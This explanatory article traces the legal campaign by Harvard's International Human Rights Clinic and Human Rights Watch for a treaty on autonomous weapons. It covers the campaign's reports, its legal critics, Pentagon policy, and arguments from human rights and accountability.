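# Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic and the legal campaign against killer robots

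## The clinic, Human Rights Watch and the method they took from earlier weapons treaties

Once activated, an autonomous weapons system selects and applies force to targets based on sensor data, without a further human decision. Since 2012 the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School has worked for a treaty on such weapons with Human Rights Watch, a New York organization that investigates abuses around the world. The two want the law to require meaningful human control, meaning enough human judgment and power over an attack. Their first joint report dealt with "fully autonomous weapons", popularly called killer robots, which have no human in the decision to fire or too little human supervision to matter.

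The campaign is still running. On November 12, 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* that civilians would be "dangerously exposed" if states failed to act at a conference in Geneva the following week. The campaign's main legal author is Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who works for both Human Rights Watch and the clinic. She and her colleagues took their strategy from the campaigns that produced treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

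### A clinic that does field research

In a law school clinic, students do real legal work under the supervision of lawyers on the faculty. David Kaye, a law professor, writes that clinics specializing in the laws of war do work ranging from training and fact-finding to litigation and high-level advocacy. Harvard's clinic covers human rights generally. According to a Harvard Law School profile, Docherty had very little teaching experience when she joined it in 2005 and took on eight projects and 16 students.

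Docherty had been a local newspaper reporter outside Boston before law school, and she started at Human Rights Watch on September 12, 2001. Six months later she was in Afghanistan researching cluster munitions, which are bombs or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of smaller munitions over an area the size of a football field. Many of the smaller munitions fail to explode and lie in the ground like landmines, sometimes for decades. She later carried out field investigations in Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia.

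Two clinic students went with Docherty to Lebanon in 2006, after Israel had used cluster munitions there. In the Harvard Gazette's *Fighting for disarmament* (2016), Docherty recalled reaching the town of Halta two hours after a submunition had killed a 12-year-old boy. He had picked it up to throw at his brother, who had been pelting him with pinecones. Students later watched the treaty negotiations and helped write papers that campaigners gave to diplomats, and at least one stood beside Docherty when states signed the convention in Oslo. When the clinic turned to autonomous weapons, it continued to write papers for diplomats, but it had no attack sites to visit because the weapons did not yet exist.

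In March 2018 the clinic brought this part of its work together in an Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative (*Bonnie Docherty Launches Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative*). Docherty founded and directs it, and other clinic staff contribute through their own projects. Besides advocacy, the initiative offers training in conflict interviews and open-source research, a mentoring scheme with alumni, and regular meetings where disarmament coalitions coordinate their plans (*The Armed Conflict & Civilian Protection Initiative*). It also runs a website on disarmament, where *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) covers this autumn's talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva and on cluster munitions in Laos.

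### One author, two employers

Bonnie Docherty is Senior Arms Advisor in the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division of Human Rights Watch, according to her contributor page at Just Security, an online journal of security law. At Harvard, she is a lecturer on law in the clinic and director of its armed conflict initiative. Because she holds both roles, what she writes or says is not necessarily the clinic's view, though readers often take it that way.

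The two organizations usually publish their reports on autonomous weapons under both names and make the recommendations jointly. Docherty was the lead author of the 2012 report, according to Harvard Law School, and of the 2025 report. Students help draft the reports, and the clinic's announcement of a 2021 report, *Legal Uncertainty, Growing Concerns Show Urgent Need for Regulation*, names three of them.

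Docherty's work is not always credited to both organizations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* page lists statements she delivered to UN meetings in February and May 2025 as the organization's arms advisor, without naming the clinic. Human Rights Watch's biography page, *Bonnie Docherty*, lists her legal advice to the campaign for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban under her Harvard post. The two organizations also publish separately. The publication list in Forum on the Arms Trade's *Bonnie Docherty* includes a 2020 paper on victims of toxic remnants of war that the clinic wrote with the Conflict and Environment Observatory, and a 2021 statement to an informal meeting on autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch issued alone.

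The clinic mostly does research and drafting, while Human Rights Watch contributes advocacy staff and its membership in the coalition that leads the campaign. Less public information is available about who settles the final wording of a joint report. The same person leads the work on both sides, so the question may rarely come up.

### The rules of war and the rule of consensus

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, limits how armed conflict may be fought. It applies whether or not starting the war was lawful. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns two of its rules.

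Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only military targets. Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, wrote it into treaty law. Proportionality bans an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Destroying a large ammunition depot may be lawful even if the commander expects some people living nearby to die, but the same expected deaths would be very hard to justify for one parked truck. Legality depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, not on the actual outcome. There is no formula for "excessive". Docherty told the Harvard Gazette in a later interview that this weighing is a legal and ethical judgment that programmers cannot write into a machine, because a battlefield can produce an infinite number of situations.

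States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty with 128 parties. The convention contains general provisions, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons, such as incendiaries. A CCW rule on autonomous weapons would probably be another protocol.

States in the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) make decisions by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". In practice, any one country can block a proposal that all the others support. *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, gives an example from March 2022. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses and drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons, had five days to meet. Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its representatives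 could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. Delegates spent two days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions with no procedural standing.

### Humanitarian disarmament as a way of changing law

Docherty calls the alternative humanitarian disarmament, which means making weapons treaties to prevent human suffering, usually through coalitions of willing states and civil society groups. In *Ending Civilian Suffering*, Docherty (2013) contrasts it with two older kinds of treaty. Security disarmament treaties, such as the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, remove weapons mainly because states fear one another's arsenals. The CCW is a hybrid, and its delegates speak of "striking a balance between military and humanitarian considerations". The humanitarian treaties on landmines and cluster munitions put civilians first and ban the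 weapons outright.

Her article is legal history, but it also implies a theory of how law changes. The cluster munitions campaign is a good example. It began with researchers gathering evidence in Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon, where they interviewed victims and military officers and recorded what the weapons did during attacks and long afterwards.

Then the campaigners had to show that existing law was inadequate. In 2003 CCW states had adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which obliges countries to clear unexploded munitions after the fighting. Its measures for preventing such remnants were voluntary, and it did not address the wide area that a cluster bomb covers when it lands. Some states proposed a protocol on cluster munitions in 2006, a few months after the war in Lebanon, but it failed because several others objected and the CCW requires consensus.

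Norway announced on the last day of that conference that it would start negotiations elsewhere. Nongovernmental groups had already organized as the Cluster Munition Coalition, and dozens of survivors campaigned alongside them. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru joined Norway in steering the negotiations, known as the Oslo Process. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a treaty by the end of 2008.

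The rules of the process helped keep the treaty from being weakened or blocked. To take a full part in the final negotiations, a state first had to endorse a declaration committing it to a new treaty on the basis of a draft text. This kept out governments that might have come to dilute it. The steering group also avoided the UN practice of adding every rival wording to the draft in brackets. Negotiators could settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, and although they never held one, a lone objector knew that they could. On May 30, 2008, after five conferences in 15 months, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Countries that join it may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or help anyone else to do so. Members must destroy their stocks within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten, and help victims.

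China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. The theory's boldest claim is that a clear ban stigmatizes a weapon and so restrains even governments that never signed. The treaty's record among its members is strong. By 2022 they had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles, including 178 million submunitions, and Human Rights Watch knew of no use by any of them. The record among non-members is mixed. In a Just Security article of May 30, 2023, Docherty wrote that the United States had used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in Yemen, and credited the stigma. She conceded that Russia and Ukraine had both used them since the 2022 invasion, but noted that NATO states had turned down Ukraine's request for more. On July 14 she published an article opposing an American transfer of the weapons to Ukraine. The long American restraint is evidence for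 the theory, but it is hard to tell whether it came from the stigma or from a lack of occasions on which American commanders badly wanted the weapon, and the stigma did not prevent the transfer when an ally wanted it badly enough.

Campaigners also have to defend a ban once they have it. Major military powers led by the United States promoted a weaker CCW protocol that would have prohibited some cluster munitions and allowed others, a few of them permanently. Human Rights Watch and the clinic published a paper against the draft in November 2011, shortly before a CCW conference was to decide on it. Fifty countries, nearly all of which had joined the 2008 convention, then blocked the protocol by declaring that there was no consensus. The consensus rule, which Docherty and her colleagues blame for most failures in Geneva, thus protected their treaty.

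The method's first step had to change for autonomous weapons. Docherty told the Gazette that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions could show documented harm, and that this "moves people to action". In 2012, campaigners against autonomous weapons could only predict harm. Their closest precedent was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which she acknowledged covers a much narrower class of weapon. Predicted harm is also open to a kind of dispute that the cluster munitions campaign mostly avoided. People in Halta already knew that a submunition could kill a child, but engineers and lawyers can disagree for years about what a future machine will be unable to do.

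### The launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Representatives of seven nongovernmental organizations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on October 19, 2012, a month before Human Rights Watch and the clinic released their first report. The report therefore cannot have prompted the coalition, though it gave the new group a legal case to present. Article 36, a British nongovernmental organization, had called for a ban in March 2012, before Human Rights Watch and the clinic did. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013), it described itself as the first such group to make the call.

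The campaign launched publicly in London on April 23, 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 organizations met there to plan strategy. In *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), it called for a preemptive ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, meaning a ban adopted before the weapons were in general use. Like the joint report, it argued that machines would lack the judgment that distinction and proportionality require, and that it was unclear who would be held responsible for unlawful deaths. The campaign added warnings about an arms race and about governments going to war more readily when their own soldiers were not at risk.

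Human Rights Watch was the campaign's first coordinator, represented by Mary Wareham, its arms advocacy director, who had worked on both the landmine and cluster munition treaties. She was still in the job five years later (Wareham, 2018). Human Rights Watch also sat on the campaign's nine-member steering committee, but the clinic did not. The campaign's list of spokespersons included Docherty as a technical expert from Human Rights Watch and gave her Harvard post in the biography underneath. The clinic has described itself as "working with" the campaign, which seems about right, since it supplies legal arguments to a coalition that others run. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, grew from 51 organizations in 2014 to more than 185 in 2021.

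### Papers, sandwiches and students

Most of the clinic's contact with governments happens around scheduled UN meetings. Human Rights Watch and the clinic release a report just before delegates arrive, and Docherty presents the argument at a side event, an informal briefing for diplomats between official sessions. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for Swift Action* (2015) invited CCW delegates to a 90-minute lunchtime side event on meaningful human control, where Docherty spoke for Human Rights Watch. She did so again at a 2016 briefing on fully autonomous weapons, and in August 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) gave her another lunchtime slot to present a new report. The practice has since extended to New York, where in May 2025 she was due to present a joint report alongside the first UN General Assembly meeting on autonomous weapons, according to the clinic's *Urgent Need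 for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

According to Harvard's profile of Docherty, students stayed up all night with her before CCW meetings, parsing treaty language over Diet Mountain Dew, and audiences nodded along at her events. A communications manager at the law school's Human Rights Program wrote the profile, so it may overstate the audiences' agreement, though the account of the students' work is easier to confirm.

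In May 2014, for example, the CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons, which states had agreed to the previous November. On the Monday before it opened, the clinic and Human Rights Watch published *Shaking the Foundations*, which extended their case from the battlefield to policing. During the conference they released a second paper, *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots*, which answered 12 arguments critics had made against a ban. Three students, Yukti Choudhary, Evelyn Kachaje and Joseph Klingler, had helped Docherty draft it, as the clinic noted in *A Second Release in Geneva*. Kachaje and Klingler went to Geneva for the talks. More than 400 people from governments, international organizations and civil society attended, a record for a CCW meeting according to the clinic's *Taking On Killer Robots*.

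## "Losing Humanity" and the lawyers who disputed it

Human Rights Watch and the clinic published their first joint report, *Losing Humanity*, on November 19, 2012. In 50 pages, they argued for a treaty and national laws prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called it the first major publication on the subject by a nongovernmental organization. Two days after its release, the Pentagon issued a policy that allowed such weapons under certain conditions, and within weeks American lawyers were criticizing the report.

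### What the report claimed

"Losing Humanity" sorted robotic weapons by the human role in the decision to fire. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on human command. With a human "on the loop", it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it operates without human involvement after activation. The report called a weapon "fully autonomous" if the human was out of the loop, or was on the loop but supervised it only nominally.

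Human Rights Watch and the clinic wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Many experts expected them within 20 to 30 years, and some expected them sooner. The two organizations pointed to precursors, such as ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and named the United States as a leader in the technology. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch, wanted an early ban because governments would be more reluctant to abandon the technology once they had invested in it.

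"Losing Humanity" makes two main legal claims about what machines cannot do. The first concerns distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians. In many recent wars fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier has to judge from behavior who is dangerous. The report describes a hypothetical in which a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human would probably understand her fear and the children's game and hold fire, but a machine might register one person running toward it and two people with weapons.

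Proportionality posed a different problem, because a machine that identified everyone correctly would still have to decide how much civilian harm the target was worth. The report's example is an enemy leader in a city. The value of killing the leader depends on the state of the war, and the expected harm depends on who is nearby, which can change in minutes as traffic moves. Human Rights Watch and the clinic relied on the Red Cross commentary to Protocol I, which describes proportionality as a matter of "common sense and good faith" for commanders, and they doubted that anyone could write either into software.

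The remaining arguments would apply even to a machine that followed the law. Robots lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing people they could lawfully kill. An autocrat could send robots against a crowd without worrying that they would refuse or change sides. Wars would also become easier to start, as the campaign warned at its launch, and civilians would suffer more of the harm. The report added shorter arguments about accountability and the Martens Clause, which later reports developed.

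### Arkin's ethical governor

The report's main technical opponent was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He had proposed an "ethical governor", software that can veto a weapon's decision to attack before the weapon fires.

The governor first applies yes-or-no tests to the sensor data, using rules drawn from the laws of war and the military's rules of engagement. The weapon may fire only if the attack breaks none of these rules and its orders require it to attack that target. The governor then estimates proportionality. It puts numbers on the strike's likely military effect and the likely damage to civilians and their property, and looks for a way of attacking that keeps that damage low relative to the importance of the target. If there is none, the weapon holds fire.

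Arkin and colleagues tried the idea in simulation. In one scenario an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters are legitimate targets, but the rules of engagement forbid strikes on cemeteries, so the governor blocks the attack. Arkin argued that a robot built this way could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. It would have no instinct for self-preservation, so it could wait for more information when a frightened soldier would shoot, and it would not act from anger.

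Human Rights Watch and the clinic found this insufficient because nobody had shown that the governor would work on a real battlefield, and Arkin had conceded that it was too early to know whether the project would succeed. They also objected that the second step replaces a judgment with a calculation, although the law provides no scale for comparing a child's life with a destroyed command post.

In the cemetery example, software can find the cemetery on a map, but it has to judge from sensor data whether the people standing there are fighters or mourners. If that judgment is wrong, the governor applies the correct rules to false information. Arkin's design therefore answers the worry that a robot would ignore the law, but it doesn't solve the problem of the mother and the toy guns. Arkin has favored a moratorium over a ban, until machines can match human soldiers.

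### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) was the most detailed legal attack on *Losing Humanity*. Schmitt chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College and had argued with Docherty in print in 2003 over the conduct of the war in Iraq.

On this account, the laws of war regulate weapons in two ways. Some weapons, such as biological weapons, are unlawful in themselves, and an army may not use them even against enemy troops. Other weapons are lawful, but soldiers can use them unlawfully, as when someone shoots a civilian with a rifle. Schmitt accused the report of blurring the two. The toy-gun example shows that a machine might break the law in a village street, but not that it would do so everywhere. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if the flaw lies in the weapon rather than in one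 setting.

A weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may still be lawful against warships far from any shipping lane. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, seeks out and destroys enemy radar transmitters. It can recognize its target without judging anyone's intentions, though it could still kill a civilian standing next to the radar.

Schmitt also argued that if these weapons could never meet the legal standards, customary law would already prohibit them and no treaty would be needed. If some of them could meet the standards, he argued, a total ban would give up weapons that might harm fewer civilians than those now in use. He considered the ban premature in any case: "No such weapons have even left the drawing board."

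*Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots*, the 2014 answer to the critics, contains a good reply to the dilemma. States have often banned particular weapons by treaty even though general rules already limited their use. A specific treaty can also cover development and production, whereas most existing law governs use, and it saves states from arguing over every new model. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties did all this, and neither required proof that every conceivable use of the weapon was illegal.

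The reply to the two-track objection is weaker. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that a few lawful uses don't make a weapon acceptable, because armies that own it will not confine it to deserts and open sea. Defenders of cluster munitions had also cited their use in empty desert, and armies then dropped them on towns. This is a sound argument for a treaty, but in making it, Human Rights Watch and the clinic implicitly give up the report's stronger suggestion that the weapons would be unable to comply with the law at all. The argument also depends on a prediction about how armies will behave, and someone who accepts that prediction could still prefer a rule that keeps such weapons away from civilians to a ban.

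### Whether a ban could hold

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors at American University and Columbia, were less interested in whether the weapons were illegal than in whether a ban would work. They set out their view in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* in December 2012 and expanded it in a 2013 paper for the Hoover Institution.

Anderson and Waxman expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. An air force might automate navigation, then the response to incoming missiles, then the choice of which threat to engage first. Each step makes sense by itself, especially if the enemy's machines are getting faster, and there is no obvious moment when the weapon becomes a killer robot. They argued that a treaty would have to draw a line somewhere in this progression, and inspectors would have trouble telling whether a weapon had crossed it. Governments that cared about the law would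 comply while others cheated. They also thought a ban ethically doubtful, since it might block machines that reduced harm. They preferred to apply existing law, including the legal reviews that states conduct before adopting a weapon, and to let common standards develop from the practice of responsible militaries. The United States would publish its own rules and urge others to follow.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic answered that a clear prohibition is easier to enforce than a set of standards, and that a ban stigmatizes a weapon even among governments that do not join it. They added that legal reviews are an uneven safeguard, since many states do not conduct them and those that do rarely publish the results. Militaries could get much of the benefit of robotics from weapons that keep a human in the decision.

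Anderson and Waxman have so far had the stronger argument on verification. The American company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can find and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, the drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A design setting and an operating procedure keep them out of the autonomous category. A cluster bomb is much easier for an inspector to recognize, because examining one of these drones would reveal very little about whether its owner would keep to the setting or the procedure in a war.

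But their alternative, a norm built on national policy, lasts only as long as the government wants it to. The Pentagon's policy is the best test of that.

### The Pentagon's rival policy

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on November 21, 2012. The timing was a coincidence, since such a policy takes many months to draft. The directive defined autonomous weapons more broadly than *Losing Humanity* did, because it included every supervised weapon that could choose and attack targets by itself.

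The directive's central rule was that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required realistic testing, trained operators and controls they could readily understand. Senior officials had to approve weapons before development and again before deployment, except for those in certain exempt categories, which included supervised systems defending ships or bases against sudden attack. The directive did not prohibit any weapon outright.

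The word "appropriate" was a deliberate choice. In 2016 American diplomats told a UN meeting that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon and its surroundings. The standard does not require a human to approve each attack. A commander who understands a weapon, chooses where and when it will operate, and expects it to stay within the law may have exercised enough judgment before launch. The campaign later demanded meaningful human control over the attack itself.

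Just Security gives an example of why this matters. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. A human selected the formation, but if the drones hunted for the tanks one at a time, the software would decide which vehicles had belonged to it. The directive does not make clear whether this is allowed, and if the swarm hit something unlawful, it would be uncertain whether the commander was responsible.

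Human Rights Watch reviewed the directive in April 2013 and gave it some praise. It regarded the policy as a temporary moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, the first by any government, but warned that officials could waive the restrictions and that the policy would expire within ten years. That description was generous, since a requirement to get approval is much weaker than a moratorium.

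The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first version on January 25, 2023 and kept its standard. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed. It acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but judged the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Over the decade, the organization had gone from welcoming the policy as a first step to treating it as an obstacle.

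A larger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

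The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and blames earlier administrations for too much bureaucracy. It requires military AI to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders accountable for its use, but it does not mention human judgment. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

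Congress could write part of the standard into law. A defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would impose rules that emphasize human judgment and responsibility. But Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the same bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Anderson and Waxman hoped that American policy would become a model that increasingly bound other countries, but the United States is still deciding how far that policy should bind its own forces.

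### Which of the report's claims have aged

The forecast of 20 to 30 years was too long, and Schmitt's remark about the drawing board was at least as mistaken. In February 2025, a little over 12 years after the report, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and Just Security says it can reportedly use AI to find, choose and strike targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report had already suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators, although the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. The Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's definition two decades before the Pentagon wrote it.

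Machines now choose targets, but this does not show that they choose lawfully. The accounts of the V2U and the Kargu-2 include no error rates, and armies have little reason to publish any. In 2012 it was reasonable to say that a computer would see only a running figure and two guns. Today's general-purpose AI models can look at a picture of a family and give a sensible account of who is frightened and who is playing, so it is no longer safe to claim that no machine could ever understand the scene.

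A more modest version of the claim is still defensible. A cheap drone has to interpret the scene with a small processor, through dust or smoke, while the enemy tries to fool it. It has to be right nearly every time, and its designers have to show this in advance for places they have never seen. This version concerns reliability, which tests could settle one weapon at a time, so it leaves more room for Schmitt's case-by-case approach than "Losing Humanity" did.

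Proportionality is harder to test because there is no agreed right answer to score a machine against. An AI model can already give a reasoned opinion on whether a strike on an enemy leader would be excessive, but two experienced commanders might disagree with it and with each other. "Losing Humanity" objects partly that a machine would judge badly, which better software can address. It also objects that a person ought to judge how many bystanders may die, however good the software is.

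Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution asked in a December 2012 post on the national security blog Lawfare whether Human Rights Watch preferred indiscriminate humans to discriminating robots. Soldiers panic, take revenge and misread what they see. If a machine spared more civilians than soldiers do, Wittes argued, a ban would still forbid it, and civilians would die because of a principle meant to protect them.

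Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, replied to Wittes on the same blog and defended the view in *Losing Humanity* that such decisions call for human judgment. *Advancing the Debate* later granted that robots would not kill from fear or rage, but said that they would also lack the compassion and the reluctance to kill that hold many soldiers back. This does not fully answer Wittes, because it does not show that losing those restraints would outweigh the gain, and it would not if the machines really did kill fewer civilians. *Losing Humanity* contained a stronger argument, that even a very accurate weapon could increase civilian deaths if it made governments readier to start wars. A comparison of soldiers with robots in a single battle would miss that effect. Anderson and Waxman replied that the same complaint applies to any technology that protects soldiers,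 including remotely piloted drones, which *Losing Humanity* did not propose to ban.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, has since taken Wittes's objection further. In *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that the campaign compares real machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels compassion at the right moment. Decades of psychological research contradict this picture. People under stress notice less, see what they expect to see and rely on mental shortcuts, and few situations are more stressful than combat. Soldiers are also at least as prone to anger and the desire for revenge as to mercy. Heller's criticism extends to the example of the mother and the toy guns, since an exhausted 19-year-old at a checkpoint might well shoot.

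Heller's psychological evidence seriously weakens any argument that treats human judgment as a reliable safeguard. It gives less support to the claim that machines would be safer, because showing that would require the missing error rates. Human and machine mistakes also differ in scale. One soldier's panic usually affects one checkpoint, while a fault in targeting software is present in every weapon that runs it and may recur across a whole front before anybody understands the problem. The evidence also does not answer the objection of principle, because a person can think it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill without believing that soldiers decide well.

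## New grounds for a ban: human rights, accountability, precedent and public conscience

Between 2014 and 2018, Human Rights Watch and the clinic added four arguments to the case they had made in *Losing Humanity*. That 2012 report had discussed some of them briefly. The four arguments depend less than the original case on how well software can tell a soldier from a civilian.

### Human rights and policing

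A government could use autonomous weapons against protesters or criminal suspects as well as enemy soldiers. In *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic therefore tested the weapons against human rights law, which applies in peace as well as war and is generally stricter about killing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids "arbitrary" killing. For police, this means that lethal force must be necessary to protect life, a last resort, and proportionate to the threat, so an officer may not shoot a sleeping suspect the way a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy. Proportionality in the laws of war protects bystanders rather than the target.

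Human Rights Watch and the clinic expected machines to fail each part of the test. A camera can detect a gun, but the intentions of the man holding it may show only in his voice and face. He may not know how to behave in front of a robot and may look threatening because he is confused. Police forces train officers to talk people down, but in 2014 the two organizations saw little prospect of a machine that could do this or restrain a suspect.

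Part of this is out of date, because AI models can now hold long, persuasive conversations, though a frightened man with a gun might not listen to one. Arkin's point about self-preservation is also stronger in policing than in war. An officer may shoot in self-defense, but a robot has no life to defend, so its designers could have it fire only to protect other people, even when it is being shot at. The human reluctance to kill, which Human Rights Watch and the clinic say machines lack, also matters less in a robot that can safely wait.

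Human Rights Watch and the clinic also argue that letting machines kill people violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that a human being should make the decision to kill and bear the moral weight of each death. A machine cannot understand the value of a life, so on this view it treats the person it kills as an object. The two groups returned to the argument in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), published for the UN General Assembly's meeting that May, and wrote that their objection would stand even if the weapons never made a mistake.

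Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) question the human dignity argument in *Programmed to Obey* because people program the weapon and decide to send it. If they set it to carry out a lawful attack, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's decision to pull a trigger. Artillery crews who fire at map coordinates do not consider their victims as individuals either, and few people think that artillery violates human dignity for that reason.

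Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, still oppose the weapons because the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never oblige them to. They cite George Orwell, who declined to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running along a trench holding up his trousers. A machine would kill whenever the law permitted it. This is a better argument than the one about dignity because it identifies people who would die even if the machine followed the law perfectly, though nobody knows how often soldiers hold fire as Orwell did. The two professors concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that engineers might one day program restraint into a weapon.

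The 2025 report also covered three rights that the 2014 report had left out. On peaceful assembly, Human Rights Watch and the clinic pointed to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the 1966 treaty and declared in 2020 that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Crowds are hard to interpret because peaceful protesters may push, cover their faces or carry mock weapons. People might also stay at home if they knew a government had such machines, even if it never used them.

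On discrimination, the two organizations cited research on three commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs. The error rate was at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it exceeded 20 percent in one system and 34 percent in the other two. In another test, an AI model predicted that wheelchairs would move forward and would have used force against a person traveling backwards in one. Training the model on more data increased its confidence without correcting the error.

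Privacy concerns arise earlier, while engineers are still developing the weapon. A system that recognizes human targets needs a lot of data about people, and Human Rights Watch and the clinic expect governments to collect it through mass surveillance. They argue that this surveillance would violate the right to privacy because it would be neither necessary nor proportionate. Collecting more data on poorly represented groups could reduce bias, but it would also mean watching those groups more closely.

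These additions broaden the case, but not all of them support a ban on autonomous weapons in particular. A weapon that targets radar transmitters, for example, doesn't need facial images or phone records. Much of the report's military evidence comes from decision support systems, which recommend targets to human officers. These are not autonomous weapons, as the two organizations acknowledge, and armies could keep collecting data for them under a ban. The gender study dates from 2018, and the companies sharply reduced those errors within about a year of its release, so testing can find this kind of bias and engineers can fix at least part of it.

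### Who would answer for an unlawful killing

Human rights law also gives victims a right to a remedy, which includes the prosecution of serious offenders. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, in which no person could fairly or effectively be held responsible for unlawful harm the weapons caused.

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to hunt for enemy trucks along a road, and it destroys a minibus full of civilians with nothing military nearby. A soldier who did this knowingly would be a war criminal, but the drone cannot be, because a crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act. International courts also try only human beings, and a machine would not experience prison as punishment.

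The operator who launched the drone wanted to hit trucks. According to Human Rights Watch and the clinic, an operator would be directly guilty only if they used the weapon intending to commit a crime. This test is probably too strict. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An operator who knew that the drone often mistook minibuses for trucks might be guilty by that standard, although lawyers usually read the statute of the International Criminal Court as requiring more than recklessness.

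The operator's commander could be liable under command responsibility, which applies to superiors who knew, or had reason to know, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But the subordinate in this case is a machine, which cannot commit a crime, so strictly speaking the commander has nothing to answer for. Even if a court overlooked that, the commander may have had no warning, or no way to stop a weapon that reacts faster than a person and may be out of radio contact. After the attack on the minibus, the commander does have some warning, but it is unclear whether it would cover only this drone, every drone with the same software, or other kinds of mistake as well.

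A programmer who meant no harm has the same defense as the operator, and there may be dozens of programmers, each able to blame the others. That leaves a civil suit against the manufacturer. Human Rights Watch and the clinic examined American law because the United States leads in the technology and is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. A military contractor there is generally immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. Another rule bars claims that arise from combat. If the victims' families overcame both rules, they would still have to prove that the weapon was defective. Civilian deaths alone would not prove this, because the laws of war allow some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed.

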